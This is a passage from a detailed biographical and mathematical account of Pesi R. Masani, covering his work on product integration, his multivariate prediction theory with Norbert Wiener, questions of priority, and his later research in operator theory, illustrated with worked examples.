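# Pesi R. Masani: mathematician, collaborator of Norbert Wiener, and Wiener's editor and biographer

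## Education in Bombay and at Harvard, and the prediction problem, to 1953

Pesi Rustom Masani (1919–1999) was an Indian-born mathematician who worked on integration, probability and functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces whose points are often functions. He is known mainly for his work with the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which they extended the theory of forecasting from one series of measurements to several series observed together. After Wiener died, Masani edited his collected papers and wrote a scientific biography of him. Masani held chairs in Bombay, at Indiana University and at the University of Pittsburgh. Hastings (2024), in *A History of the Department of Mathematics at the University of Pittsburgh*, remembers him as a distinguished scholar who kept working in his office for ten years after he had to retire.

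### From Bombay to Harvard and back

Little is recorded about Masani's early life. The mathematician S. D. Chatterji wrote a two-paragraph obituary in 2003 for the IMS Bulletin, the newsletter of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. According to Chatterji, Masani came from a well-to-do family of Bombay Parsees (Indian Zoroastrians of Persian descent), studied in Bombay as an undergraduate, and then went to Harvard for a doctorate under the algebraist Garrett Birkhoff, who wrote a standard book on lattice theory. Slavík (2007), in *Product integration in Banach algebras*, dates Masani's birth to 1919 and his doctorate to 1946. Slavík's short biography relies on Chatterji's obituary and on one in a Pittsburgh university newspaper, so where he and Chatterji agree, they are hardly independent sources. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Pesi Rustom Masani* also lists a 1946 Harvard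 doctorate under Birkhoff, and gives the thesis title as "Multiplicative Riemann Integration, in Normed Rings". None of these accounts gives his school or college in Bombay, or the year he left for America.

After Harvard, Masani returned to Bombay. Chatterji says he was Professor of Mathematics at the Institute of Science there for about ten years, which is consistent with Slavík's dates of 1948 to 1958 for his Bombay posts. What he did between his doctorate in 1946 and his 1948 appointment is unknown. The MIT Libraries catalogue lists a letter of 2 June 1956 as *P. Masani of The Institute of Science to Wiener*, which gives some independent support for the later part of his time at the Institute. The probabilist V. S. Mandrekar studied at Elphinstone College in Bombay in the later 1950s, and his family's obituary notice at Dignity Memorial credits "a mentor, Prof P. Masani" with encouraging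 his passion for mathematics.

### The product integral

In 1947 Masani published a 46-page paper, *Multiplicative Riemann integration in normed rings*, under practically the same title as the thesis. Its subject goes back to the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra, who in 1887 was studying systems of linear differential equations, Y′(t) = f(t)Y(t), where f(t) is a known matrix and Y(t) an unknown one. Over a short time Δt the solution changes by about f(t)Y(t)Δt. The new value is therefore the old value multiplied on the left by 1 + f(t)Δt, where 1 stands for the identity matrix. After m such steps the starting value has picked up the factor

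(1 + f(t_m)Δt_m) ··· (1 + f(t₂)Δt₂)(1 + f(t₁)Δt₁),

with the latest step on the left. The product integral is the limit of these products as the steps shrink, just as an ordinary integral is a limit of sums. Compound interest is the same calculation done with numbers: a bank that compounds ever more often ends up multiplying the deposit by the exponential of the ordinary integral of the interest rate.

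With matrices that last formula usually fails, because AB and BA are in general different. Write a two-by-two matrix with its rows separated by a semicolon, and suppose that f(t) equals A = (0 1; 0 0) for the first unit of time and B = (0 0; 1 0) for the second. Since A² and B² are both zero, the first stretch contributes exactly 1 + A and the second exactly 1 + B. With the later factor on the left the product integral is

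(1 + B)(1 + A) = (1 1; 1 2).

In the opposite order it would be (2 1; 1 1). The exponential of the ordinary integral, which is the exponential of A + B, is roughly (1.54 1.18; 1.18 1.54), and so agrees with neither. Masani distinguished a left and a right product integral for this reason, and pointed out that a theorem about one turns into a theorem about the other when every product is reversed. He also proved that if all the values of f commute with each other, the exponential formula holds after all. Otherwise one needs a series that Giuseppe Peano had introduced in 1888,

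1 + ∫ f(t₁) dt₁ + ∬ f(t₁)f(t₂) dt₂ dt₁ + ···,

in which t₁ is later than t₂, and so on down the line, so that each term keeps its factors in the right order.

Birkhoff had written on product integration in 1937, and Masani cites that paper alongside work by Volterra, Peano and the German mathematician Ludwig Schlesinger. Masani wanted to find the most general setting in which the theory works, and he settled on normed rings, now called Banach algebras. The elements of a normed ring can be added and multiplied, and each has a size. There is a unit element, the size of a product is never more than the product of the sizes, and every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Examples include the square matrices of a given dimension and the bounded operators on an infinite-dimensional space.

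His main theorem is that a function in such a ring has a product integral exactly when it has an ordinary Riemann integral. Volterra knew that, for matrices, the ordinary integral guarantees the product integral, though Slavík thinks Masani was probably the first to prove it rigorously. The converse first appears in Masani's paper. The general case is harder than the matrix case because, in a general normed ring, the product of two integrable functions need not be integrable, and the terms of Peano's series contain many such products. Slavík also finds and repairs a gap in Masani's argument for joining the product integrals over two neighbouring intervals. The paper then gives a product version of the fundamental theorem of calculus: if f is continuous and Y(x) is its product integral up to x, then Y′(x)Y(x)⁻¹ = f(x).

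A small counterexample from the paper illustrates how far products can differ from sums. Let f(x) be 1/x for x between 0 and ½, and −2 from ½ to 1, with f(0) = 0. Cutting the interval at ½ makes the second factor 1 − 2·½ = 0, so the product is zero wherever one samples f in the first half. Yet f is unbounded there and has no product integral. The zero factor removes the effect of the unbounded values, which no single term in a sum could do.

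### Norbert Wiener and the forecasting of one series

Wiener (1894–1964) took a Harvard doctorate in philosophy in 1913 and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919 until his death. According to Segal's *Norbert Wiener* (1992), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Wiener's major work began with his mathematical theory of Brownian motion (the jitter of a small particle in a fluid) and continued with harmonic analysis, which splits functions into waves of different frequencies. He later became famous for cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Segal describes him as a man of ideas first and of technique only second, who gained in precision from the mathematicians around him. Wiener similarly said that in his work with the young English analyst R. E. A. C. Paley in the early 1930s, he suggested the problems and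 the broad lines of attack, and Paley did most of the tightening of the argument.

The problem that later brought Masani and Wiener together starts from a sequence of random quantities x(t), one for each whole number t. For simplicity let their mean be zero. The sequence is a stationary process if its mean and correlations do not change when time shifts, so that the average of x(t+m)x(t) depends only on the lag m. Call this average c(m); then c(0) is the variance. Most processes of practical interest also have a spectral density f(θ), a function that shows how the variance divides among the frequencies θ between 0 and 2π. The two descriptions carry the same information, since

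c(m) = (1/2π) ∫ e^{−imθ} f(θ) dθ.

Linear prediction means estimating the next value by the weighted sum of past values that has the smallest mean squared error. Geometrically, each random quantity can be treated as a vector, and the average of the product of two of them as their scalar product, so "uncorrelated" means "perpendicular". The present and past values span a subspace, and the best forecast of x(t+1) is its perpendicular projection onto that subspace. The remainder, which the past could not predict linearly, is the innovation. Innovations at different times are uncorrelated because each one lies in the span of the values up to its own date, and every later innovation is perpendicular to that span.

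Ephremidze (2024), in *Stationary Processes, Wiener-Granger Causality, and Matrix Spectral Factorization*, credits the theory jointly to Wiener and Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow. Kolmogorov published his work in 1941, treating sequences in this language of projections. He found a formula that gives the smallest possible error directly from the spectral density. Wiener came to the problem from wartime anti-aircraft fire, where the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. He worked with continuous-time signals and derived the predictor from an integral equation of a kind that he and Eberhard Hopf had studied in the early 1930s. His 1942 report was secret and became public only in 1949.

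### A worked example

Let u(t) be a sequence of uncorrelated quantities with mean zero and variance 1, and let

x(t) = u(t) + 2u(t−1).

The variance of x is 1 + 4 = 5. Neighbouring values share one term, which makes c(1) = 2, and values further apart share none. The spectral density is therefore f(θ) = 5 + 4 cos θ.

It looks as if the forecast is easy. Since x(t+1) = u(t+1) + 2u(t), one would predict 2u(t) and be left with an error of variance 1. But the forecaster sees only x, and has to work out u(t) from it. Solving backwards gives

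u(t) = x(t) − 2x(t−1) + 4x(t−2) − 8x(t−3) + ···,

and here the weights double at every step. If one stops after n terms, the part left out is 2ⁿ times an old value of u, up to sign, and its variance is 4ⁿ. Going further into the past only makes matters worse. In fact u(t) depends on the future of x. Solving forwards gives a perfectly good series, ½x(t+1) − ¼x(t+2) + ⅛x(t+3) − ···, which is of no use to anyone making a forecast at time t.

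The way out is that the density has two factorizations:

5 + 4 cos θ = |1 + 2e^{iθ}|² = |2 + e^{iθ}|².

The first one matches the formula that defined x. The second says that the same process can be written as

x(t) = 2v(t) + v(t−1),

where v is another uncorrelated sequence of variance 1. This time solving backwards works:

v(t) = ½x(t) − ¼x(t−1) + ⅛x(t−2) − ···.

The weights halve at each step, and the remainder after n terms has variance 4⁻ⁿ, which tends to zero. So v(t) lies in the span of the present and past of x. In x(t+1) = 2v(t+1) + v(t), the term v(t) is therefore known at time t and is the best forecast. The term 2v(t+1) is the innovation, with variance 4.

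Forecasts from finitely many past values approach this limit quickly. With x(t) alone, the best forecast is ⅖x(t) and the error variance is 4.2. Adding x(t−1) reduces it to about 4.05, and adding x(t−2) reduces it to about 4.01. Past values do not improve a forecast two steps ahead, because x(t+2) is uncorrelated with everything up to time t, so the error variance is the full 5.

The two factors differ in their zeros. If we replace e^{iθ} with a complex variable z, the factor 1 + 2z is zero at z = −½, inside the unit circle, and dividing by it makes the weights grow without bound. The other factor, 2 + z, is zero only at z = −2, outside the circle. Mathematicians call such a factor outer, and engineers call it minimal phase. As Ephremidze explains, among all the factors with the same absolute value on the circle, the outer one has the largest possible value at z = 0. Here that value is 2,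 compared with 1 for 1 + 2z, and the error variance is 2² = 4.

Kolmogorov's formula gives the same number with no factorization at all. It says that the smallest error variance one step ahead is

exp[(1/2π) ∫ log f(θ) dθ].

In the example, log f(θ) is twice the real part of log(2 + e^{iθ}). Because 2 + z has no zero inside the circle, the average of log(2 + z) around the circle is its value at the centre, log 2. So the average of log f is 2 log 2 = log 4, and its exponential is 4. If f vanishes over a band of frequencies, the average of its logarithm is minus infinity, the error is zero, and the past determines the next value exactly. If the average is finite and the process has a spectral density, the process is regular, which means that no part of it could be predicted exactly from the remote past.

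For a single series, one can find the right factor by writing log f as a sum of waves, keeping half of the constant term and all the positive powers of e^{iθ}, and taking the exponential. In the example, the half that is kept is log 2 + z/2 − z²/8 + ···, which is log(2 + z), so its exponential is 2 + z. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For several series observed together, the spectral density at each frequency is a matrix, and the two halves of its logarithm need not commute, so that rule no longer holds in general, as with A and B above. Neither Chatterji nor Slavík connects Masani's thesis with his later work on prediction, and the link may be only one of temperament and training. But his doctorate was on what takes the place of the exponential when the order of the factors matters, and predicting several series required familiarity with that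 difficulty.

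## Work with Wiener on predicting several series at once, 1953 to 1960

### Bombay and Calcutta

Wiener left the United States on 19 December 1953 for a seven-week lecture tour of India, built around the All-India Science Congress in Hyderabad. In the second volume of his autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), he says he met Masani in Bombay, where he spent a week as a guest of the Tata Institute after visiting Hyderabad, Madras and Bangalore. Although his chapter is headed "India. 1953", the two men most likely met in January 1954, since Wiener still had Calcutta, Benares, Agra and Delhi to see before he flew home in mid-February.

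Wiener was then trying to forecast several series at once, such as the weather at two or more places. This had led him to matrix factorization, which here means writing the spectral density matrix as a factor that uses only present and past, times the conjugate transpose of that factor. He thought he had solved the problem, but he says Masani showed him that he had conceived the question too narrowly and that much remained to be done. Wiener then put all his effort into it and believed he had "close[d] the books" on it before leaving Bombay.

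Wiener finished his autobiography in February 1955 and in the same year published *On the Factorization of Matrices*, which presumably contains the Bombay solution. Two years later, he and Masani called its argument incomplete in *The Prediction Theory of Multivariate Stochastic Processes, I*. The argument left out the case in which two of the series make a zero angle, meaning roughly that combinations of one come arbitrarily close to combinations of the other.

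Mandrekar, whom Masani had encouraged as a student in Bombay, gives a later date. In *The Work of Wiener and Masani on Prediction Theory and Harmonic Analysis* (2013), he writes that their joint work began at the Indian Statistical Institute in Calcutta in 1955–56. A footnote in the 1957 paper gives the same account. The two accounts are easy to reconcile, since Masani persuaded Wiener in Bombay that the problem was bigger than Wiener had thought, and they solved the bigger problem together in Calcutta.

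The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who founded the institute in 1931, invited Wiener for seven months. According to Adamson's *Norbert Wiener and Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis*, Wiener gave nearly 60 lectures between September 1955 and March 1956, on subjects including ergodic theory, harmonic analysis and the prediction of single and multiple series. The probabilist Gopinath Kallianpur edited the lectures, discussed the new work with Wiener and Masani, and translated a Russian paper they needed. There is no record of how much of this time Masani spent in Calcutta. By June 1956 he was writing to Wiener from Bombay.

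### Why the exponential fails

Let u₁ and u₂ be sequences of uncorrelated quantities with mean zero and variance 1, uncorrelated with each other as well, and let

x₁(t) = u₁(t),  x₂(t) = u₂(t) + 2u₁(t−1).

The series x₂ has variance 1 + 4 = 5, and its values at different times are uncorrelated, so its own past doesn't help to forecast it. But someone who also sees x₁ knows u₁(t) at time t and can forecast x₂(t+1) as 2x₁(t), with an error of u₂(t+1), whose variance is 1. The past of either series doesn't help to forecast x₁. The innovation is therefore the pair (u₁, u₂), and its covariance matrix, the prediction-error matrix G, is the identity.

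For several series the spectral density is a matrix F′(θ), the derivative of a function F that adds up variances and covariances over the frequencies. With z = e^{iθ} and z̄ = e^{−iθ}, the example has

F′ = (1 2z̄; 2z 5) = (1 0; 2z 1)(1 2z̄; 0 1).

The diagonal entries are the densities of the two individual series, and both are flat. The off-diagonal entries contain everything that x₁ contributes to the forecast of x₂. The left-hand factor has no negative powers of z, so it uses only present and past values, as required.

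Here one can see the factor at a glance. The one-series recipe, which takes the exponential of half of log f, can fail for matrices. Log F′ splits into halves A and A* in the same way, but exp(A + A*) need not equal exp(A)exp(A*) when A and A* do not commute. To second order, the two differ by ½(AA* − A*A).

In the example, A is about 1.246 (−½ 0; z ½), and exp(A)exp(A*) is roughly (0.29 0.71z̄; 0.71z 5.24), which is far from F′. If exp(A) were the right factor, the two error variances would be 0.29 and 3.48, but both are 1. The value of 0.29 for x₁ cannot be right, because x₁ cannot be predicted at all.

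The product of the two wrong numbers is still 1, the correct value. The determinant of exp(A) is the exponential of the trace of A (the sum of its diagonal entries), and traces add up regardless of order. So the one-series recipe gets the determinant right even where it gets the matrix wrong, and the formula Wiener and Masani found is for the determinant.

### The paper of 1957

Wiener and Masani rebuilt Kolmogorov's geometry with vectors as the elements and matrices as the coefficients. Two random vectors count as perpendicular if every component of one is uncorrelated with every component of the other. Many of the arguments for one series then carry over almost unchanged. The main difficulty is scaling. A single nonzero innovation can always be rescaled to variance 1, but a vector of innovations can be rescaled to have the identity as its covariance matrix only if its original covariance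 matrix, G, has an inverse. In this case, called full rank, no combination of the series can be forecast without error one step ahead.

They first proved that any process with some innovation splits into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other. One is the projection of x(t) onto the remote past, and is exactly predictable. The other is regular and has the form

g(t) + A₁g(t−1) + A₂g(t−2) + ···,

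where the g's are the innovations and the A's are fixed matrices. Herman Wold had found this decomposition for one series in 1938. A sine wave of known frequency but random height and phase, buried in noise, is a typical predictable part.

The main theorem says that a process has full rank exactly when log det F′ is integrable, and that in this case

det G = exp[(1/2π) ∫ log det F′(θ) dθ].

In the example, det F′ = 1·5 − 2z·2z̄ = 1 at every frequency, so det G = 1. Kolmogorov's formula, applied to each series separately, gives error variances of 1 and 5. Forecasting the two series together reduces the product of the error variances from 5 to 1.

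The proof bounds det G from both sides. The regular part has a density of the form ΦΦ*, where Φ contains no negative powers of z and its value at z = 0 is the square root of G. So det Φ is analytic inside the unit circle, and log |det Φ| at the centre is at most its average around the circle. Hence log det G is at most the average of log det ΦΦ*. Adding back the predictable part cannot decrease the determinant of the density, which gives the upper bound.

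The proof of the lower bound starts with any forecast from finitely many past values. Its error is x(t) minus matrix multiples of earlier values, and it corresponds to a matrix polynomial P(z) that is the identity at z = 0. Minkowski's determinant inequality and the concavity of the logarithm imply that the log determinant of the error's covariance matrix is at least the average of log det(PF′P*). P never lowers that average, because det P is a polynomial equal to 1 at z = 0. The log determinant for any finite forecast is therefore at least the average of log det F′, and the same holds for the best forecast, which is a limit of finite ones.

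Wiener and Masani also showed that a process is both regular and of full rank exactly when its spectral density F′ accounts for all its variance and log det F′ is integrable. Every density matrix that meets this integrability condition can be factored as ΦΦ*. This is a theorem of pure analysis, but they proved it by taking a random process with the given density, splitting it, and reading the factor off its innovations. They admitted that the argument gave no indication of what the coefficients were.

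The formula also does not determine G. A matrix with 4 and ¼ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has determinant 1, like the identity matrix, but it describes a much worse forecast of the first series and a much better one of the second. Wiener and Masani put this problem first in their list of unsettled questions.

### Computing the forecast

In *The prediction theory of multivariate stochastic processes, II*, Wiener and Masani (1958) turned to the predictor. They assumed that the process has a spectral density F′ whose eigenvalues lie between two fixed positive numbers at almost all frequencies.

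A single series shows why the lower limit matters. Let x(t) = u(t) − u(t−1), whose density falls to zero at θ = 0. The best forecast of x(t+1) is −u(t), and to find u(t) one would add up x(t) + x(t−1) + x(t−2) + ···. After n terms the sum is u(t) − u(t−n), so the error variance is 1 for every n. Tapering the weights to zero, as 1, 1 − 1/n, 1 − 2/n and so on, reduces the error variance to 1/n, but the weights then change with n, and no single infinite series gives the forecast. The condition on the eigenvalues is enough to rule out such cases.

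It also makes an iterative method possible. Divide F′ by a constant so that it becomes 1 + M, where 1 is the identity and the size of M stays below some number less than 1. The innovation is x(t) plus matrix multiples of past values, which corresponds to a series 1 + B, where B contains only positive powers of z. It is perpendicular to the past exactly when (1 + B)(1 + M) has no positive powers. If a subscript plus means "keep only the positive powers", this condition reads B + M₊ + (BM)₊ = 0, and repeated substitution gives

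B = −M₊ + (M₊M)₊ − ((M₊M)₊M)₊ + ···.

Wiener had suggested alternating projections, which replace one hard projection with a long sequence of easy ones. Discarding powers is an easy projection. Each round multiplies by M and discards some of the powers in the result, so the terms shrink at least geometrically. Once B is known, the constant term of (1 + B)F′ is the full matrix G, not just its determinant.

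In the example one can divide F′ by 3. The only entry of B that is not zero is then the lower left one, which adds up as

−⅔z − (4/9)z − (8/27)z − ···.

The weight on x₁(t) in the forecast of x₂(t+1) is 0.67 after one round, 1.11 after two and 1.41 after three, and it tends to the correct value, 2.

Masani continued the work alone, and held visiting appointments at Harvard and MIT in 1957–58. In 1958 he published two short notes in the *Comptes Rendus* of the Paris Academy of Sciences, one on unbounded densities and the other on full-rank processes in which a missing value cannot be reconstructed exactly even from the entire past and future. He treated unbounded densities at length in *The prediction theory of multivariate stochastic processes, III* (1960). In *On the Weiner-Masani Algorithm for Finding the Generating Function* (1988), Miamee showed that the algorithms work even more generally.

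### Two series without full rank

When det F′ is zero, the determinant formula gives little information about G. For example, let x₁ be uncorrelated noise of variance 1, and let x₂(t) = x₁(t−1). Then x₂ can be forecast perfectly and x₁ not at all, so G has rank 1.

Now let x₂ be x₁ with the sign of all its high-frequency waves reversed. Each series is still noise that its own past cannot predict. But x₁ + x₂ contains only low frequencies and x₁ − x₂ only high ones. Each of these has a band of frequencies missing, so by Kolmogorov's formula its past determines it exactly. The pasts of x₁ and x₂ together therefore determine both series exactly, and G is zero. In both examples det F′ = 0 at every frequency, and the densities of the single series are identical.

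A density matrix of rank 1 has a factorization only if the ratio of the lower left entry of F′ to the upper left one is a quotient of bounded analytic functions. In the first example this ratio is z, an analytic function. In the second it is 1 on the low frequencies and −1 on the high ones, so it cannot be such a quotient, because a quotient of bounded analytic functions that is constant over a band is constant everywhere.

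In 1959 Masani and Wiener, now with Masani's name first, published a paper on factoring two-by-two densities in a Moscow probability journal. The American analysts Henry Helson and David Lowdenslager later found a criterion for matrices of any size, which depends on whether the directions determined by F′ at each frequency are those of some analytic function. In *Prediction Theory and Fourier Series in Several Variables. II* they conceded that this may be hard to check in practice, and said that the two-by-two criterion was therefore of independent interest.

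### Zasukhin's note and the question of priority

The Russian paper that Kallianpur translated was a three-page note by Viktor Zasukhin (born 1915) of Moscow State University. *On the Theory of Multidimensional Stationary Random Processes* (Zasukhin, 1941) stated both the decomposition and the full-rank criterion sixteen years before Wiener and Masani published their proofs. Zasukhin was probably dead by the time Kolmogorov presented the note on 10 November 1941. Gafarov and Karamysheva, who published a new English translation with a commentary in October 2026, cite one history in which he went missing in September 1941 and another in which he was killed near Yelnya that October.

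Zasukhin wrote the regular part as a sum over present and past innovations, and allowed for fewer innovations than series. He observed that the innovations, once scaled to variance 1 and made uncorrelated, are fixed only up to a constant change of coordinates. In the example, one could rotate the pair (u₁, u₂) through any angle and get an equally good set. He said that Kolmogorov's methods would prove all this without particular difficulty. He called the spectral questions harder, and gave the full-rank criterion without proof.

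The statistician Peter Whittle knew of the note and in 1953 credited Zasukhin with extending Wold's decomposition to several series. Wiener rediscovered the full-rank criterion in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, his address to the 1950 International Congress of Mathematicians. Wiener and Masani wrote on their opening pages that Zasukhin had begun the general theory and had announced the criterion without proof, and that Wiener's later proof had a gap. They also judged that the American probabilist Joseph Doob had not adequately justified the spectral form of the decomposition.

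Zasukhin was the first to state the decomposition and the criterion, and Wiener and Masani supplied the proofs. Nothing in Zasukhin's note corresponds to the determinant formula. Wiener and Masani wrote that nobody had yet related the prediction-error matrix to the spectrum, and Bingham, in *Multivariate Prediction and Matrix Szegö Theory* (2012), calls the formula the main result of their first paper. He also refers readers to a later paper by Whittle, from 1963, for the formula.

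Other mathematicians soon published on the same subject. Yuri Rozanov published a 50-page article in Moscow in 1958 on the spectral theory of multidimensional processes, and Bingham cites him alongside Wiener and Masani for the factorization and for processes of less than full rank. Helson and Lowdenslager's first paper appeared in the same volume of *Acta Mathematica* as Wiener and Masani's second. In *Shift Invariant Spaces and Prediction Theory*, Masani later described the three extensions of the theory as independent. That seems fair with regard to methods, although Helson and Lowdenslager took up matrices only after seeing a paper by Wiener.

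Helson and Lowdenslager used polynomial approximation instead of starting from a factorization. Wiener and Masani took the determinant of the error matrix, but Helson and Lowdenslager averaged the error variances and looked for the smallest average over all ways of recombining the series by a matrix of determinant 1. For two series, the smallest average is the square root of det G. For instance, if the errors are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and ¼, halving the first series and doubling the second makes both variances 1, and no other recombination has a smaller average.

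## Research and teaching in the United States, from about 1960

### Indiana and Pittsburgh

It is unclear where Masani worked in the first few years after his Bombay posts ended in 1958. He was at Indiana University by March 1962, when the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* received *The Time-Domain Analysis of a Continuous Parameter Weakly Stationary Stochastic Process* (Masani and Robertson, 1962), a paper on forecasting in continuous time. Masani and Robertson wrote that they had done much of the work "recently at Indiana University". They also thanked P. D. Kapadia of Bombay for help with earlier attempts, so Masani had evidently started on the problem some years before.

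The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists five doctoral students of Masani's at Indiana between 1964 and 1973, and one at Pittsburgh in 1975. He therefore probably moved to the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, but the exact year is undocumented. (One of the Indiana students, James Robertson, may be the co-author listed on the journal's cover as Jack Max Robertson.) When Hastings arrived as chairman in 1987, Masani was a University Professor, a title he shared with the statistician C. R. Rao. He had to retire in 1989 at age 70, and was the last member of the department to whom the age rule applied.

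Two of the Indiana students, Milton Rosenberg (1964) and Habib Salehi (1965), strengthened the foundations of the multivariate theory. Kolmogorov had shown that any combination of a single series' values corresponds to a function of frequency, and that the combination's variance is the integral of the function's squared size against the spectral density. For several series, the function is a row of weights Φ, one for each series, and the variance is the integral of ΦF′Φ*, where F′ is the matrix of spectral densities. If F′ lacks full rank, one cannot always integrate this product term by term. Suppose that x₂(t) = x₁(t−1). The combination x₂(t) − x₁(t−1) is zero, and it stays zero if one multiplies its weights by any function of frequency, even one too large to integrate. The separate terms of ΦF′Φ* can then have infinite integrals, although they cancel at every frequency. In a 1964 article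 in the *Duke Mathematical Journal*, Rosenberg integrated the whole product at once and proved that the resulting space of functions contains all its limits. Bingham and Missaoui (2014), in *Aspects of prediction*, cite a 1972 paper in which Salehi and Mandrekar studied the same question with operators instead of matrices, which allows for infinitely many series.

Salehi and Mandrekar also edited the volume in Masani's honour, *Prediction Theory and Harmonic Analysis: The Pesi Masani Volume*, which North-Holland published in 1983.

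### The survey of 1966

In *Book Review* (1963), Masani discussed Harry Furstenberg's *Stationary Processes and Prediction Theory* over thirteen pages of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Three years later he published a survey, *Recent Trends in Multivariate Prediction Theory*, which Bingham still considered a good summary in 2012. It covers the decomposition, the factorization and the determinant formula. It also covers whether forecasts from the last n values approach the ideal forecast as n grows, which matters in practice because nobody has an infinite past to work with.

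The forecasts themselves always do. The spans of the last n values grow with n and between them fill out the whole past, so the projections converge. The weights are less obliging. For the process x(t) = 2v(t) + v(t−1) of the first worked example, the ideal weight on x(t) is ½, and the best weight is 0.400 with one past value, 0.476 with two and 0.494 with three. The process x(t) = u(t) − u(t−1), for which no single infinite series gives the forecast, behaves worse. With n past values the best weights are

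−n/(n+1), −(n−1)/(n+1), ..., −1/(n+1),

and the error variance is (n+2)/(n+1), which tends to 1 as it should. Each weight taken singly tends to −1. Yet the total difference between the n weights and their limits is n/2, which grows without bound.

Glen Baxter had proved an inequality that rules this out for a single series when the density is positive and the correlations have a finite sum. It bounds the total difference by a constant times the total size of the ideal weights beyond the nth. Masani considered the matrix case in his survey, and Cheng and Pourahmadi returned to it in 1993. Bingham asked whether weaker conditions than theirs would suffice.

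The survey also covered processes without full rank, for which the theory was much less complete. When a process has full rank, its exactly predictable part accounts for exactly the variance that has no spectral density. This can fail when a process lacks full rank. For example, the two noise series that differ only in the sign of their high frequencies are exactly predictable, although all their variance has a spectral density. In *Full Rank Extrapolation Theory*, Isaacs (1971) explained Wiener and Masani's forecasting method and Masani's later generalization of it, and ended with a chapter on the unsolved problems of processes without full rank.

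### Innovations in continuous time

A process in continuous time has no next value to forecast. If x(t) varies continuously, in the sense that x(t+h) − x(t) has a small variance for small h, then the values just before time t already determine x(t), and the innovation is zero. New information can only arrive gradually. Olof Hanner had shown how to isolate it without using frequencies. Masani and Robertson considered his construction ingenious but somewhat ad hoc, and replaced it with a more systematic one.

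They began by turning the process into a sequence. Let U_t be the operator that shifts the process forward by a time t, and put

V = 1 − 2 ∫₀^∞ e^{−t} U_t dt.

Applying powers of V to x(0) gives an ordinary stationary sequence, and its past up to step 0 spans the same space as the past of x up to time 0. The sequence has separate steps, so unless the past determines everything, it has a nonzero innovation. Scale this innovation to variance 1, call it h(0), and shift it in continuous time to get h(t). The correlation between h(s) and h(t) is e^{−|t−s|}, and the best forecast of h(t) from the past up to an earlier time s is e^{−(t−s)}h(s). In other words, h decays towards zero at a steady rate while fresh shocks keep it going. Adding the decay back leaves only the shocks:

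ξ(t) = (1/√2) [h(t) − h(0) + ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds].

The changes in ξ over non-overlapping intervals are uncorrelated, and the variance of each change equals the length of its interval. The regular part of x(t) is then an integral over the past, ∫ c(t−s) dξ(s), which replaces the weighted sum of innovations.

Masani and Robertson conceded that their method gave no really new results about single stationary processes. They wanted to settle questions about time without going through frequencies, and called mixing the two "cumbersome and roundabout". They also had a practical reason, since the method works for isometries (operators that preserve lengths but may have no inverse), where the usual spectral tools fail.

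### Measures with perpendicular values

The process ξ is an example of what Masani called an orthogonally scattered measure, the subject of a 57-page article he published in *Advances in Mathematics* in 1968. Such a measure assigns to each set A a vector ξ(A) in a Hilbert space, which is a space with lengths and angles, possibly of infinite dimension. Disjoint sets have perpendicular vectors, and the vector of their union is the sum of their vectors. For the innovations, A is an interval of time and ξ(A) is the change in ξ over it. In another example, A is a band of frequencies and ξ(A) is the component of the process in that band.

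Let μ(A) be the squared length of ξ(A). By Pythagoras' theorem μ adds up over disjoint sets, so it is an ordinary measure, and for sets that overlap the scalar product of ξ(A) and ξ(B) is μ(A ∩ B). The basic result is that

‖∫ f dξ‖² = ∫ |f|² dμ.

If f takes the value c_k on the set A_k, the integral on the left is the sum of the vectors c_k ξ(A_k). These vectors are perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is the sum of |c_k|² μ(A_k). Taking limits extends the result to other functions. A problem about random quantities then becomes one about ordinary functions, and finding a best forecast means finding the nearest function of a certain kind.

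A separate theory is needed because the usual way of integrating against a vector measure can fail. If one unit of time is divided into n equal pieces, each piece has a vector of length 1/√n. The lengths add up to √n, which grows without limit as n increases, so an integral that depends on the total length breaks down. An integral that uses the perpendicularity of the vectors still works, because the squares of their lengths always add up to 1.

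In *Stochastic Mappings and Random Distribution Fields II. Stationarity*, Gașpar and Popa (2018) derive a spectral representation for random fields too irregular to have values at single points. They do this using measures whose covariance on two sets depends only on the sets' intersection.

### Dilations

A dilation represents something awkward in one Hilbert space as the projection of something simpler in a larger one. For example, the three edges at the corner of a cube are perpendicular, but they appear to meet at 120° when viewed along the cube's diagonal through that corner. A dilation goes from this flat picture back to the perpendicular edges of the cube.

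The forward shift of the process h, for example, is a dilation of exponential decay. Projecting h(t) onto the line through h(0) gives e^{−t}h(0), so on that line the shift looks like exponential decay. The shift itself preserves every length, and the new shocks supply the variance that the decay appears to lose, 1 − e^{−2t}. Béla Sz.-Nagy had proved in 1953 that every continuous one-parameter semigroup of operators that never lengthen a vector has such a dilation.

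Masani gave the idea a general setting in *Dilations as Propagators of Hilbertian Varieties* (1978). In this setting, each point λ of a set has a vector x(λ), and a rule s moves the points. A propagator is an operator that takes x(λ) to x(sλ) for every λ. If the points are times and s moves each one forward a step, the propagator is the shift of a process. A propagator that preserves lengths exists exactly when s leaves all the scalar products of the vectors unchanged, which for times is the definition of a stationary process. In the same year Miamee and Salehi showed that a large class of nonstationary processes are projections of stationary ones. For example, replacing every second value of uncorrelated noise with zero gives a nonstationary process, since its variance alternates between 1 and 0. This process is the projection of the noise onto the span of the remaining values.

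### The factorization in operator theory

Masani had linked forecasting to operator theory in 1962. Arne Beurling had proved in 1949 that if multiplication by z maps a nonzero closed space of square-integrable analytic functions on the disk into itself, the space consists of the multiples of a single function with absolute value 1 on the unit circle. Masani derived this theorem and Wold's decomposition from the same lemma about isometries, which Paul Halmos had recently used. Let S be an isometry and L the part of the space perpendicular to everything S produces. Then L, SL, S²L and so on are perpendicular layers, and S has an inverse on what remains. In forecasting, S is a step back in time, the layers are the innovations, and the remainder is the remote past.

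The worked example with the two factors 1 + 2z and 2 + z also fits this picture. One can write

1 + 2z = (2 + z) · (1 + 2z)/(2 + z),

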